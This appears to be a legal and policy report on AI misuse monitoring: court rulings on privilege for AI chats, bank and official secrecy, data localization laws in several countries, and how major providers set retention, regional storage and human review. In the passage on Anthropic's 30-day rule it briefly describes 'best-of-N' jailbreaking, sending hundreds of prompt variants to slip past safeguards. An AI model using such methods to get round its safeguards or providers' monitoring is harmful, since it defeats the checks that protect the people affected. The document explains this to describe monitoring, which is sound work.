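American courts began to rule on AI chats in 2026. A federal judge in New York decided the best-known case, *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the chats, and prosecutors wanted to read them.

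Rakoff held that neither privilege nor work product protected the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the privilege claim. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff thought it was a closer question whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but decided that against him too. Work product protection failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

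In a footnote to the opinion, Rakoff wrote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. Rakoff did not ask whether any Anthropic employee had read the chats. He counted the company's right to collect and disclose them against confidentiality, so a promise of purely automated inspection would not have made the chats confidential under those terms. But he suggested that if the lawyers had directed the work, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant helping a lawyer can.

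Other courts have been more protective, mostly of people representing themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) summarises two federal decisions. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a Michigan judge treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, even if it had administrators "somewhere in the background". In Morgan v. V2X, a Colorado judge held that storing material with an outside provider does not automatically end work product protection.

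Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that a Texas judge sided with those courts in June in Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive. The judge privately read a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations, then ruled that such material could qualify as work product. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* reports that the judge protected most of the chats. It also describes a court blocking a subpoena to OpenAI for another litigant's account.

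These decisions depart from Heppner on work product but leave its ruling on privilege largely untouched. A litigant normally loses work product protection only by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, and disclosure to a safety reviewer at an AI company does neither. Privilege is easier to lose because disclosure to almost any outsider can end it. Baker Donelson counted at least eight rulings in about four months, all from trial-level courts. No appeals court had reviewed the question by June 2026, so the law remains unsettled.

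Lawyers also disagree about how far Heppner applies to business services. The National Law Review argues that the ruling depended on consumer privacy terms and the absence of a lawyer's direction, and that changing either would change the analysis. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning covers some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Both can be right, because a business contract that forbids training and disclosure answers Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but an employee who uses a chatbot without a lawyer's involvement is still not consulting a lawyer. A clause that lets the provider's staff read flagged prompts gives an opponent another argument against privilege.

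Courts can also restrict AI use through protective orders, which control what litigants do with each other's documents. Baker Donelson describes the order in Morgan, which allows confidential material in an AI tool only if the provider's contract forbids training on the material or disclosing it, and allows deletion on request. The deletion requirement could exclude some of the most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' storage for Fable, so a law firm subject to such an order might have to use an older model or obtain an exemption.

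### Banks, inside information and DORA

Bank secrecy rules vary greatly between countries. Under Article 47 of the Swiss Banking Act, bank employees and agents who reveal client information face up to three years in prison. Luxembourg lets banks share client secrets with outside suppliers if clients have accepted the outsourcing, the type of information shared and the supplier's country, though the rules are looser for some suppliers supervised in Luxembourg. In Germany, bank secrecy rests mainly on the contract between the bank and its client. An AI provider that offers all European banks the same monitoring terms could therefore cause a criminal offence in Switzerland even if those terms comply with German law.

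US rules allow banks to share customers' financial details with service companies under suitable contracts. Examination reports and other confidential supervisory information are more sensitive because they belong to the regulator. The Federal Reserve lets a bank give such material to a technology supplier that needs it, but the supplier must agree in writing to use it only for the contracted service. An AI provider that keeps a prompt containing this material to investigate misuse by other customers may conflict with that restriction.

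Banks also handle inside information, meaning unpublished facts that could move a share price. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids anyone who has it from disclosing it outside the normal course of their work, and companies must keep lists of everyone with access to it. If a bank asks a model to check a draft takeover contract and a classifier flags the prompt, a human reviewer at the provider could learn of the takeover before it is public. An automated check poses much less risk because nobody who could trade on the information sees it, but the risk returns if staff can open the logs.

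The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how EU financial firms use outside technology suppliers by setting requirements for their contracts. Under Article 30, the contract must name the regions or countries where the supplier and its subcontractors process and store data, and require the supplier to give notice before changing them. It must also protect the confidentiality of the data and let the firm recover it. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulators the right to inspect the supplier. DORA does not forbid suppliers to inspect prompts, and it does not distinguish between inspection by software and by people.

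DORA covers all but the smallest insurers. If the Frankfurt insurer switches on AWS's European routing and a misuse log in another EU country stores a copy of a medical report, the contract has to account for that location. If the model's host hires an inspection service, that service may count as a subcontractor, which the insurer must also record and assess. The insurer can do all of this and still breach section 203, because a DORA-compliant contract does not make a disclosure necessary.

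### Government work and controlled data

German public officials have their own duties of secrecy. Section 203(2), included in the Bundeswahlleiterin's translated extract, *German Criminal Code (StGB)* (2019), protects both secrets that officials learn through their work and personal details collected for public administration. Authorities can often share those details with each other, but an AI company is not an authority, so it would have to qualify as a helper. An official whose unauthorised disclosure endangers important public interests can receive up to five years in prison under section 353b.

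American defence companies must also consider the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control technical data about weapons. Showing such data to a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. A provider with a US data centre therefore still needs reviewers who are US citizens, permanent residents or members of certain protected groups. The State Department does not treat a foreign employee's theoretical access to the data as a release, whereas the EDPB's guidance suggests that granting access could already count as a transfer.

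ITAR exempts encrypted data sent or stored abroad, but only if the data stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient and no third party has the means to decrypt it. The exemption does not cover prompts that are inspected for misuse in readable form. An automated check run in the United States under the control of authorised staff avoids showing the data to a foreign reviewer.

The rules for classified information are stricter still. In the United States, a person normally must have a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know the particular information before seeing it. Agencies must also keep the information on approved systems. A provider can run misuse checks inside such a system with cleared staff, but it cannot copy the prompts to its ordinary monitoring centre.

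### Contracts and internal policies

Many regulated companies could lawfully allow some outside inspection but have promised others not to. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains why 30-day storage stalled business buyers of Anthropic's most capable models. They would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material before letting Anthropic hold their data, but none of these requirements is a statutory ban on misuse monitoring.

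Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a US financial security group, worked with Anthropic on acceptable terms. The group's president, Scott DePasquale, said they had defined who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Customer pressure contributed to Anthropic's later policy change.

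Contracts and internal policies are often stricter than the law because they leave less to judgement. A corporate client may forbid its law firm to put any of its documents into an AI tool, even where professional rules would let the firm use a carefully chosen supplier. A bank's policy may ban outside storage of a whole category of documents, including harmless ones. Promises to individuals can also restrict what an organization does with its records. HIPAA lets patients ask a hospital to restrict the use of their records. The hospital can usually refuse, but if it agrees, it may have to keep that patient's file out of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI requires customers to ensure that they have not accepted any restriction that could affect OpenAI's use of the records.

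Companies can change their own contracts and policies, so a bank's board could approve storage by Anthropic. But they cannot waive secrecy that protects someone else. A German hospital's board, for example, cannot release its doctors from their duty to a patient. Clients of German lawyers can expressly waive some of the safeguards in section 43e, including the test for services abroad, because those safeguards exist for the clients' benefit.

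## Laws that keep data inside a country

Customers can rarely waive a data localization law, whereas clients can waive some of the secrecy rules that protect them. Governments adopt localization laws partly for their own purposes, such as keeping records within reach of local police. The GDPR's transfer rules set conditions for sending data abroad but do not require anyone to store it in Europe. Several other countries require local storage, and a few also forbid processing the data abroad.

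### What a foreign inspection service can still receive

Some laws only require a company to keep a copy of the data in the country. Unless another rule forbids it, the company can also send the data abroad, so a foreign inspection service could receive full prompts. These laws conflict more with deletion than with central monitoring. A provider that offers zero data retention (ZDR) normally keeps no copy, so a storage duty could force it to create the record its customer wanted to avoid.

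Laws that require data to be stored only inside the country rule out keeping a log of prompts abroad. A foreign service might still check a full prompt in memory and then delete it, if the law allows temporary processing abroad. To compare requests over weeks, the service would need to keep totals or coded records, and it could keep coded records only if the law no longer treated them as protected data.

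If a law also requires data to be processed in the country, even a half-second check abroad is unlawful, so the inspection has to run locally. A monitoring service abroad can receive alert totals, but it can receive coded records only if the law doesn't cover them.

Many countries instead allow data exports under conditions such as consent, an approved contract or a government assessment. Once the exporter has met these conditions, a foreign service can receive anything, including full prompts. The conditions may become stricter as more people's data leave the country, so a provider that exports only flagged prompts can face an easier procedure than one that exports complete logs.

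Few countries fit a single description. India, for example, restricts payment records much more than other personal data.

| Country | Data covered | Rule | Effect on cross-border inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Personal data, and data that officials class as "important" | Export on conditions, with local storage for critical infrastructure and large data holders | Full prompts can leave only after consent and often a further procedure; anonymous totals can leave |
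| Russia | Citizens' personal data | First collection only in Russian databases | Prompts cannot go straight into a foreign log; lawyers dispute later copies |
| India | Payment records | Storage only in India | Brief processing abroad is possible, but not a foreign log |
| India | Other personal data | Export allowed unless the government restricts it | Full prompts can leave for now |
| Vietnam | Personal data and data that users generate | A copy in Vietnam, plus a filing for exports | Full prompts can leave, but a copy may have to stay |
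| United Arab Emirates | Health records | Storage and processing only in the country, with exceptions | Inspection normally has to run locally |
| United States | Large sets of sensitive data about Americans | Limits on access from six countries | Reviewers and vendors linked to those countries face limits |

### China's export procedures

China controls data exports through three laws. The Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in October 2025, contains the clearest storage requirement. Article 39 requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in China, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). These operators include companies in finance, energy and transport whose failure could seriously endanger national security or the public. An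 operator that truly needs to send the data abroad for business reasons must first pass a government security assessment.

The Data Security Law of 2021 extends the controls on important data to other companies. Important data broadly means data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health, and officials decide what qualifies. Under export rules from March 2024, a company may assume that its data are not important unless officials have told it otherwise or publicly announced that they are (Hao's translation, *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, 2024). This helps AI providers, which would struggle to judge whether a factory's prompt touched on national security.

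The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), also from 2021, is closer to the GDPR. Article 38, in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), lists three main routes for exports: a security assessment, certification by a specialised body, or a standard contract with the foreign recipient. Article 39 also requires the exporter to tell people which foreign recipient will get their data and why, and to obtain their separate consent. If the Frankfurt insurer had a Shanghai branch, Article 39 as worded would require the branch to get each claimant's consent to send the claim to a named foreign inspection service.

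The PIPL also lacks the GDPR's legitimate-interests basis, which most misuse monitoring in Europe would have to rely on. It allows processing needed to meet a statutory duty, so a provider has a firm legal basis for monitoring that Chinese law requires. If the provider chose on its own to look for biological weapons research, for example, it would probably need consent.

The 2024 rules choose the export procedure by counting the people whose data a company has sent abroad since January 1 of the current year. For companies outside critical infrastructure that export no important data, the levels are:

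- **Fewer than 100,000 people, with no sensitive data:** no assessment, contract or certification.
- **100,000 to 1 million people, or fewer than 10,000 if the data are sensitive:** a standard contract or certification.
- **At least 1 million people, or at least 10,000 if the data are sensitive:** a security assessment, which remains valid for three years.

Medical and financial details count as sensitive, so the Shanghai branch would need a contract or certification to export even one medical report. The thresholds make it easier to export only the prompts that a local filter has flagged. Suppose the branch handles claims from 200,000 patients a year and the filter flags prompts concerning 1,000 of those patients. The branch would need a security assessment to export every prompt, but only a contract or certification to export the flagged ones.

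Some exports are exempt from these procedures. One exemption covers emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or property, but like the GDPR's exceptions, it does not suit routine monitoring. Free trade zones may publish "negative lists" of data that still need a procedure, and companies in the zone can export anything else without one. China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026) notes that the benefit depends on which industries and data a list covers.

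Another exemption covers foreign data that a company brings to China for processing and then sends out again, as long as no Chinese personal or important data are added. The EDPB treats sending such data back out of Europe as a transfer. An inspection centre in Shanghai could therefore send findings about foreign customers back abroad more easily than one in Dublin. But the Shanghai centre would lose the exemption if it added Chinese personal data, which it would need to do to find a campaign that involved both Chinese and foreign customers.

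Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* explains that data can generally leave China freely if they are neither personal data nor "important data". A company should therefore be able to export a count of last week's alerts. Records that identify users by code are less likely to qualify, because the Cybersecurity Law lets companies share data without consent only if nobody can identify the person or restore the identifying details. The records would not meet that condition if a company's Shanghai branch could reverse the codes.

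Chinese regulators have been enforcing the export rules more actively. Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, lists cross-border transfers as one of three priorities. In July 2026, Shanghai's regulator announced that it had fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for exporting personal data without meeting the assessment requirements. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls it the highest fine yet under the export rules. The regulator did not explain which exports broke the rules.

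*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a smaller case that is more informative for misuse monitoring, in which a Shanghai technology company was fined because its Windows software sent data to overseas data centres without an assessment. The data included names, phone numbers, device settings, operating systems and length of use. Providers use similar device and usage details to link suspicious accounts, so linking accounts centrally would not become lawful just because the prompts stayed in China.

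Chinese law also limits whom a provider can tell when monitoring uncovers a crime. Article 41 of the PIPL requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign courts or police any personal data stored in mainland China, and the Data Security Law sets a similar requirement for data of all kinds. A provider that received a US order for a log in Shanghai would face much the same conflict between US and local law as it would for a log in Frankfurt.

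### Russia's rule on first collection

Russia's 2014 localization rule applies when a company collects data. Lidings, a law firm, compares the old and new wording of Article 18(5) of the personal data law. The old version required an "operator", roughly a controller, to use Russian databases. The new version, in force since July 1, 2025, forbids recording or storing Russian citizens' data in foreign databases during collection. A few exceptions remain, including court proceedings and journalism, but none fits misuse monitoring.

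EPAM Law's *Localisation of Personal Data and Special Categories of Data Subjects* (2025) points out that the prohibition now formally applies to everyone, not only operators. An inspection service working for a customer could therefore break the rule itself, whereas previously the customer was responsible for complying.

Lawyers disagree about what data companies may send abroad after collecting it in Russia. Recording Law's *Russia Data Privacy Laws* (2026) says foreign copies remain lawful if the original collection and the main database are in Russia. The law firm Denuo warns that regulators may object to companies that use a Russian database only to hold data briefly before sending it abroad. EPAM Law sees a risk that regulators will read the amendment as an almost complete ban on foreign servers.

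The narrower reading fits the text better. The prohibition applies "when collecting" data, and Russia still has separate rules for cross-border transfers, which would have little purpose if nearly all foreign storage were illegal. On this reading, a Moscow hospital that already holds a patient's file could send part of it to a foreign inspection service after notifying the regulator. If the patient typed the same details directly into a foreign chatbot, the provider would risk breaking the rule by storing them, because its foreign log would be the first database to hold them. A filter that stored nothing might escape the rule, but a cautious provider would not rely on that argument.

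### Where US companies do not sell their models

The conflict with Chinese and Russian law is mostly theoretical for the largest US developers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users in mainland China, as Jiang's *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026) notes, and neither offers its models in Russia. They therefore have no authorised customers in either country whose prompts they could monitor centrally.

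Some Chinese developers still reach foreign models through relay services, which act as intermediaries and which Jiang describes as a thriving grey market. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays kept user data on their servers without adequate encryption, and that using them could lead to unauthorised data transfers. The US provider may see only the relay's account, with many people's requests mixed together. It could receive Chinese personal data without knowing whose data it is or having a contract that covers exporting it.

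Relays that offer AI services to the public in China can break Chinese law even if they never send data abroad. HexCode reports that regulators warned a company in Jiangsu for not completing a required security assessment; its two websites passed questions to several AI models. Chinese regulators can also have foreign AI services blocked if those services do not comply with Chinese rules. Relays therefore have good reason to avoid attention and would give little help to a US provider that wanted to monitor their users more closely.

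The question is more practical in India, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, where both US companies offer their models.

### India's open exports and closed payment records

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies transfer personal data abroad by default, provided they follow any conditions or directions from the central government (EY, 2025). The government published detailed rules in November 2025, but the provisions on transfers do not apply until May 13, 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*.

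Those rules let the government impose localization later. It can designate a company as a "significant data fiduciary", a controller with extra duties because of factors such as the amount and sensitivity of its data. Baker Botts' *India Notifies Final Rules for Digital Data Protection Act* explains that, on a committee's recommendation, the government may require such a company to keep specified personal data and the associated traffic data in India. India had not designated any company when McDermott Will & Emery's *India's new privacy law is here* appeared.

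The reference to traffic data could matter more to misuse monitoring than the limit on personal data. If the government required network addresses and times of use to stay in India, a foreign team could receive little more than totals, and the provider would have to link accounts inside the country.

India already has a much firmer rule for payment records. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, ordered payment companies to store full transaction details only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of an international payment. Guidance from 2019 lets companies process payments abroad if they delete the data held abroad within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. In July 2021 the central bank barred Mastercard from adding new Indian customers for failing to comply with the order, and it lifted the ban almost a year later.

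A card company that used an AI model to sort disputed transactions would probably put protected records into its prompts. Keeping those prompts abroad in a 30-day misuse log would conflict with the order. Checking them quickly abroad is more likely to comply, although the guidance is about payment processing and does not mention AI. The safest arrangement is to keep the log in India and send abroad only alerts that contain no transaction details.

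### Vietnam's local copy

Vietnam replaced its main cybersecurity law on July 1, 2026. The new law requires companies that provide online services and handle personal or user-generated data in Vietnam to store that data there. Foreign companies within its scope must also open a branch or representative office, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Cybersecurity Law to come into effect 1 July 2026*. Government regulations determine how these duties apply.

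These details could determine whether the law affects AI providers. Under the previous decree, from 2022, a foreign company had to store data locally only if someone had used its service to break the cybersecurity law and the company had failed to cooperate with the authorities. Local storage had to last at least 24 months. The decree also defined user-generated data mainly as account names, login details and similar records, a definition that does not obviously cover prompts. The decree was due to lapse on June 30, 2026, and the government was still drafting a replacement when Conventus Law's *Vietnam Cybersecurity and Data Protection* described the change. If the new decree covers prompts and drops the old conditions for local storage, a provider could not offer true zero retention to Vietnamese users.

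The storage duty does not prohibit keeping a second copy abroad. A separate law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, governs exports of personal data. The exporter must assess the transfer's impact and file the assessment with the authorities within 60 days of the first transfer. An inspection service in Singapore could therefore receive full prompts before officials had seen the assessment. Another law, in force since July 2025, adds stricter controls on data that the government classes as "core" or "important".

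### Health records in the United Arab Emirates

A 2019 federal law in the United Arab Emirates prohibits storing, processing or transferring health data abroad if the data relate to care provided in the country. Fines range from 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams (about $136,000 to $191,000). A later ministerial decision allows exceptions for purposes such as telemedicine and laboratory tests abroad, but it contains no general exception for AI misuse monitoring.

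If a clinic in Dubai drafts discharge letters with an AI model, the model and the misuse filter therefore both have to run in the country, along with the database. A flagged letter should also stay there while someone reviews it. OpenAI can process requests in the Emirates for a few models, but the clinic would need to check that misuse review happens there too. Letting a reviewer in San Francisco open the letter remotely would probably defeat the purpose of keeping it in Dubai.

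### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The United States has no general localization law, but since April 8, 2025 it has restricted certain countries' access to Americans' sensitive data. The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) prohibits some transactions and allows others only under conditions. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to CustomsMobile (2025), a copy of the regulation.

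The rule applies once a transaction reaches a threshold, counted over 12 months, of 10,000 people for health or financial data, 1,000 devices for precise location data or 100 people for human genomic data. A misuse log covering a large American hospital group could easily pass the threshold for health data. A provider may not sell such data to a buyer in one of the listed countries. It may hire a vendor or employee there only if it meets federal security requirements, which limit what the vendor or employee can see.

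The rule can apply even if the log is kept in Virginia. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the rule also covers people and companies associated with the listed countries, including vendors and contractors. It covers an inspection company in Singapore if Chinese companies own at least half of the business, and a reviewer who lives in China and logs in to a server in the United States.

Coding the records helps less under this rule than under privacy laws, because the rule counts data towards its thresholds even if a company has anonymised or encrypted them, on the theory that a foreign government could match them with other sources. Masking the data can still help a provider meet the security requirements for vendors. Sharing only the total number of alerts would be safer, since a total contains no records about individual Americans.

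The rule does not stop a US provider from bringing records to the United States, so a central monitoring system there is still possible. But it makes a single worldwide team harder to assemble, because some staff could not have the same access as their colleagues. It would also hinder any Chinese AI company that wanted to inspect American customers' prompts from Beijing, even though China's own rules might let the company send its findings back.

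### Monitoring on behalf of the state

Some governments that restrict foreign access to prompts also require providers to inspect them. Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), in force since August 2023, requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law, the provider must respond with measures such as a warning or suspension, keep the records and report the user's conduct.

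The same measures forbid providers from unlawfully keeping or sharing identifiable prompts. Rules for human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect in July 2026 and are stricter about sharing. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) summarises them as barring providers from giving user interaction data to third parties. A Chinese provider may therefore have to report a conversation to a regulator in Beijing but not be allowed to show it to an inspection service abroad.

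Other duties make domestic monitoring easier. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep relevant network logs for at least six months, far longer than Anthropic's 30 days, but does not specify that the logs must contain prompts. Messaging and similar services must check users' real identities, which should help them recognise one person behind several accounts. Operators must also assist the police and state security agencies.

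Chinese and American monitors would look for some of the same misuse. China's Cybersecurity Law prohibits hacking tools, theft of data and online fraud, all of which US providers also try to detect. But Chinese providers must also suppress content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Much of that content would be lawful political speech in the United States.

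Public enforcement in China has focused on content. A national campaign against AI misuse removed more than 5.61 million items and led to action against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and other AI services tightened their checks on training data and outputs. The campaign's figures include ordinary social media posts, so they do not measure how much misuse the AI companies found in their own users' prompts.

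Vietnam similarly combines local storage with access for the authorities. MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025) reports that companies must give user information to the Ministry of Public Security when it asks. If a company has a local office and a local copy of its data, the ministry has staff it can contact and data they can hand over. A misuse log that a provider created to catch hackers could therefore help the ministry identify a user whose only offence was something they wrote.

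These differences limit what national monitoring systems could usefully share. If a Chinese provider sent an American one a safety signal marked "illegal content, severe", the recipient could not tell whether the user had planned a cyberattack or criticised the government. A signal marked "ransomware" would mean much the same in both countries.

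## How regional and zero-retention services have split monitoring

Few of the laws described so far mention AI misuse monitoring, so the companies that sell AI models have had to decide how much of it a customer in Frankfurt or Tokyo can switch off. They implement those decisions through settings such as storage region, retention mode and permission for human review. Many of the settings are stricter than the law requires, and some changed during 2026 because customers objected.

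### OpenAI's conditions for storage outside the United States

A business that buys directly from OpenAI can store its data in the United States and keep the ordinary misuse logs. To use any of the other nine regions, it must sign a contract amendment and get OpenAI's approval for a setting that restricts those logs.

| Region | Where the model runs | Setting the customer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
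| United States | In the region | None |
| Europe (the EEA and Switzerland) | In the region | Modified abuse monitoring, ZDR, Private Retention or Safety Retention |
| United Arab Emirates | In the region for three older models, otherwise possibly elsewhere | Modified abuse monitoring or ZDR, plus a separate approval |
| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Possibly elsewhere | Modified abuse monitoring or ZDR |

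Zero data retention (ZDR) goes slightly further than modified abuse monitoring because OpenAI also ignores any instruction from the customer's software to store an answer for later use.

The wider choice in Europe matters when OpenAI suspects serious misuse. It could impose Safety Retention, which lets staff read flagged prompts, on the Frankfurt insurer for a particular model, and the insurer would still qualify for European storage. If OpenAI did the same to a customer in Tokyo, that customer would no longer meet the published conditions for Japanese storage with that model.

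OpenAI's European region includes Switzerland, which is outside the EEA. This causes little difficulty under the GDPR because the European Commission has recognised Swiss data protection as adequate, but using the region could break a promise the insurer had made to keep data inside the EU.

Data residency in the storage-only regions covers less than the name suggests. OpenAI stores content locally only when a feature requires storage, such as when a customer submits a large batch of requests to run later. If a Japanese company with ZDR sends ordinary prompts, OpenAI stores almost nothing in Japan and may process the prompts in another country. OpenAI offers two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, with residency only in the United States and Europe, so customers in the storage-only regions cannot get them on these terms.

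OpenAI's residency promise excludes "system data", which covers billing and usage records as well as profiles of the people who use the service directly, support requests, and the templates that developers write to fix the format of an answer. If the insurer's template had a field called "suspected fraud" or "HIV status", OpenAI could store that field name outside Europe, but not the answer that filled it.

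Besides using these records to link accounts centrally, OpenAI may be able to keep classifier results. OpenAI describes these results as metadata derived from customer content, and under modified abuse monitoring and ZDR it promises to exclude the content itself. Under that wording, OpenAI could compare a customer's suspicion scores over several weeks without holding the prompts that produced them.

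OpenAI makes customers who choose either setting responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies. The insurer therefore takes over some of the monitoring, but it may have no one who can recognize an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards.

The GDPR does not require OpenAI to combine European storage with reduced logging. With a legal basis and suitable safeguards, a provider could keep ordinary misuse logs in Europe and employ Europeans to read them. Microsoft's standard service comes close to this.

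### Microsoft's regional log stores

Microsoft keeps its misuse records in the geography the customer chose for its account, even when processing happens elsewhere. With a "DataZone" deployment in an EU country, Microsoft may process a prompt in any EU country, and with a "Global" deployment, anywhere it runs the model.

Unlike Microsoft, AWS stores the log wherever it processed the request. Microsoft's arrangement is easier to describe to a regulator, though neither is more lawful in itself.

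Staff can open a stored prompt only if the system has flagged it or it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern of use. The second condition lets reviewers read prompts that looked harmless when they arrived. Microsoft promises that reviewers will be in the EEA for models deployed there, but makes no matching promise for India or Japan.

Microsoft specifies where its European reviewers are but not which Microsoft company employs them, and the GDPR's transfer rules depend on both.

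Once Microsoft approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, the customer can confirm the change by checking that "ContentLogging" is set to "false" in the account's technical settings. If the remaining automated checks detect severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of further restrictions. A hospital that cannot lawfully accept human review would have to show in some other way that it had not misused the service, or risk losing access to the model.

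Reviewers can't compare prompts across geographies because each geography's prompts are stored separately. But Microsoft's commitment to local storage covers only prompts and outputs, so the company could still compare abuse scores across geographies if its other privacy commitments allow it.

### Google's different terms for different models

Google's current arrangement depends on which model a customer uses and its type of contract. For most of its own models, Google Cloud stores logs of suspicious prompts in the region the customer selected, and it logs prompts only from customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated "master agreement" are exempt from logging by default.

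A small clinic that signed up online could therefore have its flagged prompts stored, while a multinational bank with a negotiated contract would have none stored, even though the clinic's prompts may be more sensitive. No privacy law makes this distinction, and it makes little sense as a way of finding misuse, because criminals can steal a bank's credentials as easily as a clinic's. According to an earlier version of Google Cloud's terms, customers without negotiated contracts could request an exemption through a form in August, but the form was gone by November.

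Google has a different arrangement for "Google Frontier Models", a category that so far contains one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It may log all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but keeps the logs inside the customer's environment. Automated systems analyse patterns of use and turn the text into what Google calls "anonymized shingles". Shingles are short overlapping pieces of text, which a system can compare to find near-copies without comparing whole documents. They could reveal that the same malicious prompt was used at two companies, although a user who reworded it would be harder to catch.

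For customers with master agreements, Google does not allow its staff to read these logs, and it says this meets zero data retention (ZDR) standards. Google uses the term more loosely than OpenAI does, because a log still exists and a court could order the customer to preserve it.

Google keeps complete logs for "Advanced AI", and customers cannot encrypt them with their own keys. In August, Google said it analysed these logs with automated tools, but it now says "Google and Model Providers" do. If Anthropic's systems analyse the Fable 5 records inside Google's cloud, that would explain how Google can require sharing with Anthropic while Anthropic says the data stays with Google. European law could still treat such remote access as disclosure to Anthropic.

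Google says in its general terms that Advanced AI logs stay in the customer's selected region, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives a US location for OpenAI's flagship models. Unless a customer has ZDR, Google stores their prompts, files and responses there for up to 30 days. The second document is more specific, so it is probably the one to rely on. If the Frankfurt insurer used GPT Astra through Google, it should assume that its medical reports would be logged in the US, whatever region it had selected.

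The insurer could avoid the log by asking Google for zero data retention, but OpenAI decides whether to approve the request. Any approval OpenAI has already given for its own service does not carry over to Google's. The setting that stops the software from storing answers does not switch off the log. Even if OpenAI approved the request, Google would still record operational and billing details, such as how much text the insurer sent and how long the model took to respond.

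### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The largest dispute over these settings began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted customers with fewer safeguards. Anthropic required that prompts and outputs for both models be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered them. The rule was aimed at organisations that had bought zero data retention. Consumers and businesses on standard terms saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

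Anthropic justified the rule by saying it needed to detect misuse across requests. Its examples were espionage, extortion campaigns and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

The rule caused particular trouble at AWS. Until then, model developers had never received the prompts customers sent through Bedrock, its model-rental service. To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to switch on a mode called "provider_data_share", and AWS warned in its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

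Customers could easily find the opposite statement. In a shorter notice that month, AWS (2026) advertised that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". Anthropic's page on the policy also says the retained data stays in AWS, but that wording may not date from June because Anthropic has since revised the page to cover a later model.

According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, AWS amended its service terms on June 10 to require customers' consent before it transferred their content to Anthropic. In its mid-June user guide, AWS also told customers that it would share Fable 5 prompts and outputs with Anthropic for up to 30 days. A customer who read the terms and the guide in June should have assumed that Anthropic would receive its data.

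### What customers objected to

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* that AWS had given up its position as a neutral broker between businesses and AI developers. Many companies had approved Bedrock because the developers never saw their data. With Anthropic receiving prompts, those companies had to reconsider contracts, lists of subcontractors and the legal basis for each use.

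InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* collected reactions from users. One in Germany called the change a "deal breaker". Another, who worked with health data, had a business associate agreement with AWS and asked how to get one with Anthropic. HIPAA requires such a contract, so this problem was legal as well as commercial.

Farris also worried that US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to obtain records from Anthropic. AWS is an American company too, so this objection is weaker than it looks. But prompts that AWS had previously not kept would now exist for 30 days, and a second American company would hold them.

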